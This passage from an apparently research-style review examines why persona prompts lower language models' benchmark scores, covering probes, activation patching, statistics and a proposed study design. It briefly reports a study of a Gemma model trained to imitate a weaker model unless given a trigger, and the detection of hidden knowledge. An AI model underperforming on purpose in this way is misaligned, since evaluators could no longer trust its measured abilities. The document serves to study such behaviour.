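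Researchers studying lower scores could mistake a flipped probe for evidence that the model has lost the right answers. A flipped probe still separates right answers from wrong ones, but in reverse order. If the model had lost the answers, the scores for right and wrong ones would overlap. Probes can also fail because the test data differ from the training data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) reduced this problem in most cases for probes of deception and sycophancy by using only three directions derived from personas. They didn't test whether this also works for probes of right and wrong answers.

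*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a prompt may also change what a model believes. In its example, Gemini played Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the role. If that is right, a model that contradicts its baseline answer under a persona isn't necessarily holding back that answer.

### Recognising the right option

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) is a closer match to a benchmark with a low-ability persona. Its method borrows from a police technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto recorded a model's hidden state at the end of each answer option, then averaged the difference between right and wrong options over questions the model could answer. The result is a direction in the model's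 hidden states. On a new question, the method takes the option furthest along that direction as the one the model represents as correct.

When eight models were prompted to contradict what they knew, the method identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models didn't know the answer to, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained to imitate a weaker model unless it received a trigger. On questions where it hid an answer it knew, accuracy was 0.63 (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.74), compared with 0.34 on questions it didn't know. So it often still recognised the right option while answering like a weaker model. A version trained to answer wrongly in a simpler way reached 0.85. Imitating weakness may therefore disturb recognition more, but the wide interval makes it hard to be sure.

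Accuracy also fell, as it should have, after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), dropping to the same level as on questions whose answers the model had never known. A persona that caused real capability loss might produce a similar drop on questions the model gets right at baseline. But high accuracy would show only that the model recognises the answer. The imitation also came from training, so a persona prompt might work differently.

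### Swapping activity between two personas

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a hidden state. Activation patching copies part of the network's activity from one run of the model into another to test what that part does.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a small example. One prompt states that the linguist will see the student, then asks the model to complete "the student will be seen by the". The other prompt is the same but with an actor instead of a linguist. Researchers run the model on the actor prompt but replace its activity at one layer and one word with the activity from the linguist prompt. If the model then answers "linguist", the copied activity carried the information that decided the answer. The swap works at the word "actor" in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers, so the information evidently moves from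 that word to the end as the model processes the prompt.

Poonia and Jain (2025) used activation patching to study personas on MMLU in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B, and the prompts began with lines such as "You are a good student" or "You are a bad student". They also prefilled the reply so that the model had to give its answer letter straight away.

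For each of ten pairs of personas, they took the questions that the first persona got right and the second got wrong. They then copied activity from the right run into the wrong one and calculated

Δ = (change in the right letter's score) − (average change across all four letters)

Suppose a swap raises the right letter's score by 0.6 and the average score of the four letters by 0.2. Then Δ is 0.4, so the swap has favoured the right answer in particular.

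### Which parts of the model mattered

Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Swapping the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 or the attention in layers 9 to 11 consistently had the largest effects across the ten pairs. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs build a representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers then use. They also found that swapping eight of the attention layers' components, called heads, shifted the output strongly towards the right answer, while swapping four others shifted it away. Some of these heads gave unusually high attention weight to words for race or colour.

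Swapping the first MLP's activity at the persona word alone had nearly the full effect. This is less surprising than it sounds, because that early in the model the persona word is almost the only thing that differs between the two runs, so replacing its representation is close to replacing "bad" with "good" in the prompt. The result for the middle attention layers is more informative, because it suggests where the persona starts to affect the choice of letter.

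The drops in score were tiny. The probability of the correct letter averaged only 0.27 percentage points lower for personas such as "bad" and "dumb" than for personas such as "good" and "bright". Of about 14,000 questions, the good student got 272 right that the bad student got wrong, and the reverse happened on 245, a net difference of 27. If a coin toss had decided each of those 517 questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The largest net difference in any pair was 54 questions, or 0.4 percentage points, between a helpful assistant and a White student. Those two personas also differ in role, so the racial label may not be the whole cause.

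The experiment therefore mostly explains what decides close calls. It may explain little about score drops of more than a third, like those in the 2023 study.

### Suppressed or never computed?

In the bad student's run, the model may have worked out the right answer and then suppressed it, or the persona may have interfered with working it out. Patching in activity from the good student's run can restore the right answer in either case.

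The location of the effect also leaves open whether it is capability loss or answer-channel failure. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides multiple-choice answering into judging the options and then connecting the chosen one to its letter. Interference with the first stage would be capability loss, while interference with the second would be answer-channel failure. According to research summarised in *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), attention in a few middle layers selects the answer letter. Poonia and Jain's result could therefore reflect answer-channel failure, but layer numbers don't correspond exactly across models.

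It is also unclear whether a persona and the model's knowledge occupy separate parts of the network. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traced a persona's style to particular attention heads and found that changing only those heads generally reduced accuracy on MMLU less than broader changes did. But *DPN-LE* (2026), which edited a network's units that respond to personality traits, found that some of them are also used for general knowledge. Both studies changed the network's activity directly, which could do more damage than a persona prompt does.

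Copying activity in the other direction, from the bad student's wrong run into a neutral run, would be more informative. If the neutral run then gave the right answer without having the question to work from, the wrong run must have contained that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a roughly similar experiment without personas, in which hidden states from written reasoning could be used to recover the right answer even though the reasoning ended in a wrong one.

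## When does a persona really make reasoning worse?

If a model scores lower on algebra when given the persona of someone whose favourite colour is green, role-play is a poor explanation, because a person's favourite colour gives them no reason to be bad at algebra. Worse reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation. The same is true when the persona is an expert in the subject being tested. Researchers have found lower scores with both kinds of persona, mostly in small and mid-sized open models, but it is harder to show that the reasoning itself got worse.

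### Names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out three criteria for how a persona should affect performance. A model given a persona with expertise in the task should score at least as well as it does with no persona. Irrelevant details, such as a name, should make no difference. Relevant details should change the score in the expected direction, so a persona with a degree should do better than one with only primary schooling.

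They tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. The irrelevant personas were single lines such as "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green." There were 12 names and 6 colours, and for each task the researchers took the worst result in each set:

robustness = lowest score with an irrelevant persona − score with no persona

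Irrelevant details in a persona should not affect scores, but they had a significant effect, mostly negative, in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the set of details. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger size didn't help. Llama-3.1-70B was among the worst affected, with significant effects of colour in 59 per cent of tasks.

Picking the worst persona raises the chance of finding a significant drop by luck. If no colour had any effect and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of a significant drop by luck, the worst of six would show one about 14 per cent of the time. For twelve names the figure is about 26 per cent. Both figures assume independent results, but answers to the same questions overlap, so the true figures are probably lower. The low end of the reported range, 14 per cent, is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the high end, 59 per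 cent, is far too high for luck. A regression on all the irrelevant personas, not only the worst ones, also found a significant average drop.

The colours are better evidence than the names. "Fatima" or "Gustavo" might call up a stereotype that the model then role-plays, but it is hard to think of a stereotype about people who like green. Still, neither result shows that the model reasoned worse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers with search patterns, so failed extraction could also explain a drop.

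Persona details that should matter had modest effects on average. Each step up in education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 3.5 points over the five steps. A favourite colour, which should be irrelevant, sometimes lowered a model's accuracy more than a complete lack of schooling usually did.

### Experts who score lower

In the 2023 study, giving a persona a named profession nearly closed the gap between personas, so we might expect that an expert persona wouldn't hurt performance. *Principled Personas* found that this was usually true, with experts doing better than no persona, or not significantly worse, in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks.

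In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a more consistent loss of accuracy while developing PRISM, a method that applies a persona's influence only to requests where it helps. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6 per cent with no persona, 68.0 with a minimal persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a STEM expert", and 66.3 with a full description of about 150 tokens. The paper highlights the smallest drop, to 68.0 per cent.

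Each question was scored by the most probable option letter, so neither refusals nor badly written reasoning can explain the drop. An expert role also doesn't call for acting ignorant. But the persona might still have changed how the model matches answers to letters.

The table shows MMLU accuracy for the five models in the main comparison. "Random persona" is the average over the study's 12 personas, which included a critic and a safety monitor as well as subject experts. The last two models are small and were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

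| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Matched expert | Random persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | no default to remove | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Llama's 22-point drop looks more like a failure in how it gave its answers than lost knowledge. It scored 21.8 per cent on social-science questions, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The "expert" persona for those questions was just a helpful assistant, which gives a model no reason to avoid right answers. With the same persona, Llama scored 68.0 per cent on the miscellaneous subjects that MMLU groups as "Other". A habit of picking one letter could explain the social-science score.

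The system prompt holds the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. If the persona replaced the default instructions there, some of its apparent effect may come from their absence. Emptying the system prompt lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points even without a persona. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.4 points, so Qwen's result is more convincing.

MMLU is largely a test of recall, and a one-letter answer leaves little room for reasoning. Hu and colleagues also give an example that looks more like a reasoning failure. They asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it answered 35/36 because only 1 + 1 gives less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3. The full persona describes a mathematician who demands correctness and double-checks every calculation, so the error doesn't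 fit the role well.

Across the ten mathematics questions in that test, a judge model's average mark for Mistral fell from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10 with the matched persona, while its average for Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 8.50 to 8.35. The persona seems to have made Mistral's working worse. These averages are better evidence than one answer, which could be bad luck, but ten questions are still very few.

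### Does the extra text distract the model?

A persona adds text unrelated to the question, and that alone might lower the score. Researchers can test this by replacing the persona with neutral text of the same length in the same place. If the score drops just as much, the persona's content is not needed to explain the drop. If the score stays at baseline, the content matters, but it could matter through role-play, a stereotype or a change in style. The "Human" persona in the 2023 study, which barely lowered scores, is close to such a control.

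Studies of models that read both images and text have used stricter controls. *MoGround* (2026) took questions that each model could answer from an image alone and added different kinds of text. All seven models tested made the most errors with the image's true caption and the fewest with neutral filler of the same length. A caption from another image and a scrambled version of the true one fell in between, so text was most distracting when it was both relevant and readable.

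Length can matter more on other tests. *Back to the Question* (2026) replaced distracting images with plain black ones of the same size. This removed much of the loss on three tests, but about three-quarters of Qwen2.5-VL's loss remained on a fourth. A persona study would therefore have to measure the effect of length on its own questions.

The persona's length seems unlikely to explain most of the MMLU drop that Hu and colleagues found. A five-token persona lowered the score by 3.6 points, and adding roughly 145 more tokens lowered it by only another 1.7.

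Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, gave models personality traits without adding any persona text to the prompt. They did this by strengthening some units inside the network and suppressing others. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings lowered scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered them most, by an average of 39.5 percentage points.

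So a persona-like change can lower reasoning scores without distracting text. But the ten settings were the high and low ends of five traits. If high and low extraversion both make a model worse at reasoning, the damage they share probably comes from interfering with the network rather than from the personality. Changing the same number of randomly chosen units would help check this. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effects on reasoning were close to noise.

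### From recalling facts to following instructions

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may switch a model into an "instruction-following mode" that interferes with recall. This possible explanation fits their findings that personas improved performance on some writing and extraction tasks but lowered MMLU scores, and that a "safety monitor" persona made the model refuse more harmful requests. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their personality settings raised scores on an instruction-following test by 11 to 15 points.

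The largest test on recent models found that they followed rules less well when given a role. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took role-play requests from real users' chats and made two versions of each, one with the role and one without. Both versions included the same checkable rules, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. The role lowered strict compliance by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, and differences in reply length didn't explain the drop.

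The two results may be compatible. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the persona was itself an instruction and could compete with the rule about commas. Chen and colleagues put no persona in the prompt, so none could compete with the other instructions. If that's right, "instruction-following mode" is too broad a term, because a model may follow the role more closely while following the rest of the prompt less closely.

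Breaking a rule about commas isn't a loss of reasoning ability, but a model that breaks one when given a persona may also stop ending its replies in the format required to extract its answers.

### A different way of working

A persona may also change how a model goes about a problem. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe this with a simple model in which the persona affects only the style of the reply, and the style affects the chance of reasoning correctly. Accuracy is then an average over styles:

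accuracy = sum over styles of (chance of using the style × accuracy in that style)

Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of problems right when it writes out full working and 40 per cent when it gives a quick remark. If it writes full working 90 per cent of the time at baseline, it scores 76 per cent. If a persona makes it write full working only half the time, it scores 60 per cent, although it is no worse at either style. This drop counts as capability loss, as does carelessness from a model playing a bored teenager.

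The formula would also cover deliberate errors, since one of the styles could be "answer wrongly to suit the role", with an accuracy near zero. We can therefore use it to explain how a persona could lower scores, but not to determine which kind of error the persona caused.

Expert personas don't make models reason less. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini expert roles on 1,140 open questions. Retrieving a specific role for each question made the answers substantially longer. A judge model rated them as showing more expertise but less clarity, and the average score across six qualities barely changed, from 4.39 out of 5 without a role to between 4.35 and 4.38 with one. A bored teenager persona might shorten the reasoning, but researchers would need to measure its length rather than assume that it shrinks.

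Training can change how much style matters. Oh and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever a program confirms its final answer. In their theory, doing this with personas in the prompts changes an accuracy of *μ* to

*kμ* / (*kμ* + 1 − *μ*)

where *k* is above 1 and grows as the training puts more weight on the reward. With *k* = 9, the 76 and 60 per cent in the example become about 97 and 93, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to less than 4.

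Their experiments showed a smaller benefit. They tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 16 personas on MATH500, a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Training | Lowest persona score | Highest persona score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.6% | 46.0% |
| Rewards for right answers, no personas | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| Rewards for right answers, with personas | 41.0% | 48.6% |

The original model averaged 42.5 per cent, so most of the personas scored close to the highest. The standard deviation was 3.8 points, most of it due to the lowest-scoring persona. The set included personas with different levels of education, so role-play may explain its low score. The training may have made the model less willing to act ignorant, as well as better at reasoning in unfamiliar styles.

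### Unsure what the task is

"Your favorite color is green" followed by an algebra problem is a slightly strange request, and the model may treat the colour as a clue about what the user wants. A prompt that says "You are a physically disabled person" is even more ambiguous, because the user could want the model to solve the problem or to show how such a person might answer it.

There's only indirect evidence that this uncertainty lowers scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of their answers. They also tried having models answer without a persona first, then revise the answer in the role. These remedies made models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but made smaller models do worse overall. Perhaps the persona's purpose had been unclear to the larger models, while the longer prompts confused the smaller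 ones.

Clearer instructions can't settle whether uncertainty or role-play explains a lower score, though. Telling a model that a detail shouldn't affect its answers removes uncertainty about how to use the detail, but it also instructs the model not to act on it. We would expect the score to rise under either explanation.

### What happens when the prompt is removed

If a drop remains after the persona prompt is gone, the loss may be in the model's weights.

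Hu and colleagues produced a loss of that kind. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, to train models to give persona-style answers without a persona in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU then fell from 71.7 to 67.4 per cent, and there was no persona in the prompt to remove. Llama and Mistral lost almost nothing, so such training doesn't always lower scores, but the trained characters discussed in the previous section could have the same problem. PRISM adds a switch that turns the adapter off for requests where it doesn't help, which returned Qwen's score to 71.7.

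If a model's score recovers when the persona is removed, we still can't tell whether the model was making errors in character or had temporarily lost some ability. Suppose it answers 398 to 17 × 24 under a persona and 408, the correct answer, without it. The model may have been playing a character who gets the answer wrong, or the persona may have interfered with its arithmetic, and either would stop when the persona was removed.

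The same goes for asking the model to drop the role later in the conversation, since a correct reply may come from a new and better attempt.

### Small effects and recent models

Some studies find very small differences between personas. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested five gender personas on GPQA, using the 2023 instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best and worst personas differed by only 2.2 percentage points. If this test used the same 455 questions as the study's main experiment, that is a difference of ten questions, which could easily be noise.

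A small gap between personas doesn't mean that having a persona has a small effect. The table gives both measures for gender.

| Model | Gap between best and worst persona | Average change from no persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4 | 18.0 |

DeepSeek-V3's five personas scored within 4.4 points of each other but differed from the baseline by an average of 18 points. They must all have moved in the same direction, though the averages ignore signs and so don't show whether scores rose or fell. Comparing only a man with a woman would have missed this larger effect. The same model changed by only 4.3 points on average with race personas, so the instruction to mirror a persona can't be the whole explanation.

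Personas can also have little effect on decisions. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) asked four models to set priorities for a board game similar to Risk while playing different characters. When the models set the priorities directly, the choice of character made little difference. Clearer differences appeared only when the models first filled in a personality questionnaire in character and the researchers converted the answers into priorities.

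For models released in 2026, the best evidence is the study by Ji and colleagues, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With a persona, the change in factual correctness ranged from a loss of 4.6 percentage points for Claude to a gain of 9.1 for the largest Qwen3.5 model. But a judge model scored these open-ended answers, and the direction of the effect changed when the researchers used judges from other model families. Scores for following strict rules fell by 17 points for Claude, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini, and these results are much more reliable because a program checked whether the models followed the rules.

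Those models are no longer the newest, and there seems to be no published accuracy benchmark of personas on their successors. The controlled comparison by Oh and colleagues gives only modest support for the idea that the effect has faded because so much recent training rewards right answers. When the training prompts contained no personas, rewarding right answers raised the ratio of the worst persona's score to the best from 0.62 to 0.68 in mathematics, but lowered it slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, on easy programming problems.

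Results from older models may not carry over to current ones. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 personal attributes changed models' opinions, decisions and social judgments. They then reworded the prompts. In all six models they tested, effects estimated from the old wording predicted the new answers less well than effects estimated from the new wording. They didn't study accuracy, but if even a new wording calls for new measurements, the drops in ChatGPT-3.5 are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a current model.

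## How would a study separate the explanations?

Refusal counts, forced choice, reasoning traces and hidden states each leave at least two of the explanations possible. Using all four on the same questions could rule out more, because they have different limitations. No published study seems to have combined them all, so the design below is a proposal, though researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

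### The conditions

The study would use three versions of the persona prompt. The first tells the model to imitate the persona's ability, as in the 2023 instruction to mirror its "knowledge and abilities". The second tells it to keep the persona's voice but answer as accurately as it can. The third doesn't mention ability. The second version matters most because it keeps the text and manner of speaking that might disturb the model's reasoning, but removes the reason to answer incorrectly. If scores still drop with that version, lost ability becomes a more likely explanation. If they no longer drop, role-play becomes more likely.

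Luz de Araujo and colleagues came close to this comparison, but they used a single prompt that told the model both to match the knowledge expected of the persona and to keep irrelevant attributes from affecting its answers. A change in score under that prompt could come from either instruction.

The neutral persona "a human" needs the same three versions, because the instruction "answer as accurately as you can" might raise scores by itself. As further controls, the study should also test the model with no persona and with neutral text as long as the persona text. Sturgeon and colleagues used this kind of length control with their probes, replacing facts about a character with questions and answers on subjects such as Antarctica.

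The study would run each of the eight prompts twice, once with free answers and once with forced choice after written reasoning. With 400 questions, that gives 16 conditions and 6,400 replies. Any follow-up, such as "try again", should use the same words in every condition. Ji and colleagues let a simulated user continue each conversation, and they note that only the first turn was a controlled comparison, because the user then reacted to different replies.

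The voice-only instruction may not work. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, gave simulated users a high or low appetite for risk and then asked about an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case. When the prompt stated a colour preference, changing the risk appetite moved the colour choice by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6 per cent of 477 test scenarios. When the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference, the choice moved that much in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. These shifts occurred even though the models correctly reported having no preference.

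"Your disability has no bearing on chemistry" resembles the statement of no preference, so it could fail in the same way. "Choose the correct answer" is probably better wording because it is an instruction. Asking the model whether the persona affects its answers wouldn't be a useful check.

### What each explanation predicts

A dagger marks a prediction that another explanation in the same row shares.

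| Measurement | Refusal | In-character error | Capability loss | Answer-channel failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with no answer, counted by a person | More | No change † | No change † | No change † |
| Drop when the model must pick a letter after reasoning | Smaller † | Same † | Same † | Smaller, if the format of free replies was the problem † |
| Drop when told to imitate the persona's ability | Larger † | Larger † | Same † | Same † |
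| Drop when told to keep only the voice | Smaller † | Smaller † | Same † | Same † |
| Neutral text of the same length | No drop † | No drop † | A drop, if extra text is the cause | No drop † |
| Reasoning trace | States an inability | Right result, then a wrong answer †, or a wrong step † | Wrong step † | Right result, then a wrong answer † |
| Options in a different order | Does not apply | Choice follows the content † | Choice follows the content † | Choice stays at the same letter, if position is the problem |
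| Right answer in the hidden states | Often present † | Present † | Absent | Present † |

No single row separates all four explanations. Refusals are easy to identify from the first row, and changing the order of the options shows whether the model favors a position. In-character error and capability loss predict the same result in most rows. Their predictions differ in the two instruction rows and in the hidden states, and sometimes in the trace, when the model openly changes a correct result to suit the role.

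The instruction rows assume that the model follows the instructions. Models simulating fifth-graders mostly didn't, so an imitation instruction that doesn't increase the drop is only weak evidence against role-play. Refusals that come from safety training would probably persist under the voice-only instruction too. A below-chance score would also be evidence of in-character error, but few drops are large enough to take a score below chance.

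### A paired comparison

Suppose a model answers the same 400 questions at baseline and under a persona, with these invented results:

| | Right under the persona | Wrong under the persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| Wrong at baseline | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The score falls from 70 to 60 per cent. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 80 questions on which the two conditions disagree:

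statistic = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

If the persona made no difference, each of those 80 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side. The statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 10-point drop is 2.2 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.7 to 14.3. If each condition had used a different set of 400 questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For models that get about half of them right, pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce it from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

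The right interval depends on whether a claim is about accuracy on a benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's statistical guidance, draws this distinction. The interval of 5.7 to 14.3 is for the wider population, and the interval for these 400 questions alone would be narrower.

### Following the 60 lost questions

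The test shows that the persona lowered the score, but not how. The next step is to apply the other measurements to the 60 questions that the model got right only at baseline. These counts are also invented.

| Step | Result | Questions | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the baseline five more times | Right fewer than four times, so never reliably right | 15 | 45 |
| Read the persona replies | No answer: refusal | 14 | 31 |
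| Mark the replies by hand | Right answer that the program missed: answer-channel failure | 4 | 27 |
| Read the traces | Right result, changed to suit the role: in-character error | 6 | 21 |
| Read the traces and rotate the options | Right result, but the chosen letter stays the same: answer-channel failure | 3 | 18 |
| Give the voice-only instruction | Answers become right: probably in-character error | 7 | 11 |
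| Repeat the voice-only runs | The same kind of wrong step each time: probably capability loss | 5 | 6 |
| None of the above | Unclassified | 6 | 0 |

The first step, which is easy to forget, identifies losses due to chance. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will sometimes happen to be right at baseline and wrong under a persona. The 20 questions that changed from wrong to right give a rough idea of how often this happens. If the persona never really helps, all 20 gains are due to chance, and around 20 of the losses should be too. The first step found only 15, so the later rows probably still include a few chance losses.

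Forced choice can help estimate how many answers the model could recognise among the 14 questions it refused. If it picks the right letter on 9 of them, when guessing would give 3 or 4, it could probably recognise about 7 of the answers, though all 14 still count as refusals.

The six openly changed results are much better evidence of in-character error than the seven that recovered under the voice-only instruction. Some of those seven may have come from rushed working that the request for accuracy corrected, which would make them capability loss. The five results classed as capability loss are also uncertain, because the model may have kept acting out the stereotype despite the instruction, as the simulated users did with their phone cases.

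Scores on the full set of questions provide a check on this sorting. The refusals and in-character errors account for 27 of the 400 questions, or nearly 7 points. If the model answers all 27 correctly under the voice-only instruction and little else changes, the drop should shrink from 10 points to about 3. If it shrinks only to 8, the sorting is wrong somewhere. The order of the steps also matters, because a reply can show more than one kind of failure and is classified by the first step that detects one.

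### How much the settings change the result

All of this uses one wording of the persona prompt, and another wording might give a different drop. In *Persona Non Grata* (not the safety study mentioned earlier, which has the same main title), Guerra-Solano and Li measured how much results change with wording and temperature. They gave five open models 41 personas, counting "a human" and no persona, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They used 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four of the task and three temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's word choice more random.

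They measured three kinds of instability:

- **Accuracy:** the average gap in a persona's accuracy between two settings, in percentage points.
- **Outcome:** how much the personas' ranking changes, with more weight on settings in which the personas score further apart.
- **Questions:** of all the questions a persona gets right in at least one setting, the share that it doesn't get right in every setting.

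| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Accuracy instability | Outcome instability | Question instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.6 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 5.8 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

The question measure is very strict, so its figures can look alarming. A model with a 98 per cent chance of getting each question right in each setting would still score about 62 per cent, because a question counts as failed if the model gets it wrong in any of the 48 settings. With only 12 settings, the figure for Qwen2.5-14B falls to 32.1 per cent.

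The wording of the task caused more instability than the temperature or the wording of the persona. The best and worst personas also differed between a setting chosen as stable and one chosen as unstable. A study that tests only one setting may therefore name a persona as the worst when it is the worst only in that setting.

Some of the variation, though, comes from differences in what the prompts mean. The four persona wordings included the bare persona, "You are" followed by the persona, and the 2023 instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. In the proposed design, these would be separate conditions, and only paraphrases would count as wordings of the same condition.

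The paper's figures also contain a good example of answer-channel failure. The program could find no answer in 13.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies with the bare persona, and in 25.5 per cent with the mirroring instruction. Accuracy across all replies fell from 46.5 to 40.5 per cent, but among readable replies it was 53.6 per cent with the bare persona and 54.4 per cent with the mirroring instruction. Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that unreadable answers can't explain the differences in performance overall. That seems right for the larger models, where such answers were rare, but for this model and this pair of wordings, they could explain the whole drop.

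### How many wordings and runs?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error of an average score. A simplified version for the drop under a persona is

variance of the drop = *Q*/*N* + *W*/*V* + *E*/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

for *N* questions, *V* wordings and *R* runs of each wording. *Q* is how much the persona's effect varies between questions, *W* is how much the average effect varies between wordings, and *E* is the noise between runs. More questions reduce the first and last terms but do nothing for the middle one.

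In the worked example, *Q* and *E* add up to the variance per question, 0.19. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part in paired comparisons, so suppose *Q* is 0.07 and *E* is 0.12. For *W*, suppose the drop has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings, near the middle of the figures for the five models, so *W* is 0.03², or 0.0009. This is a rough guess, because those figures describe accuracy rather than the drop. Using each task wording for both persona and baseline would cancel some of the variation.

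| Wordings | Runs of each | Replies per question | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3.3 points |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1.8 points |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 1.7 points |

Eight wordings cost as much as eight runs of one wording and help far more. A sensible minimum is the number at which wording adds no more error than the choice of questions does:

*V* ≥ *W* × *N* / *Q* = 0.0009 × 400 / 0.07 ≈ 5.1

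Six wordings, run once each, would be enough here. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends six to ten wordings for language models that grade learners' writing. In Kishore's simulated data, running one prompt five times raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to only 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

The number of wordings needed depends heavily on the model. The same rule gives one wording with the standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B and 20 with that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Messing also found that wording had little effect on MMLU without personas, with accuracy between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four prompts. A small pilot is the only way to know, and it should run each wording at least twice. *Brittlebench* (2026) points out that with single runs, the apparent effect of wording includes run-to-run noise.

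Even if wording were not a problem, running the same prompt repeatedly could reduce the standard error only so far. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated results on the same programming task. At 0.95, nearly all the variation comes from differences between tasks, so unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error by less than 3 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent at 0.59. Paired comparisons gain more from repetition because pairing has already removed much of the variation in task difficulty.

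Sorting individual questions, however, requires repeated runs. A question that the model gets right half the time has a 19 per cent chance of passing a test that requires four right answers in five. If the test requires eight in ten, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A reasonable plan would be to run all 400 questions once with each of six wordings in each of the 16 conditions, for a total of 38,400 replies, and then run only the lost questions ten more times.

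### What each level of access allows

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can still do most of this, including every step in the table of 60 questions if the company shows the reasoning traces. They can also estimate answer probabilities roughly by asking each question many times. Ren and colleagues sampled 20 replies per question from eight models that they could reach only through an interface. With 20 replies, the standard error of an estimated probability can be as high as 11 percentage points.

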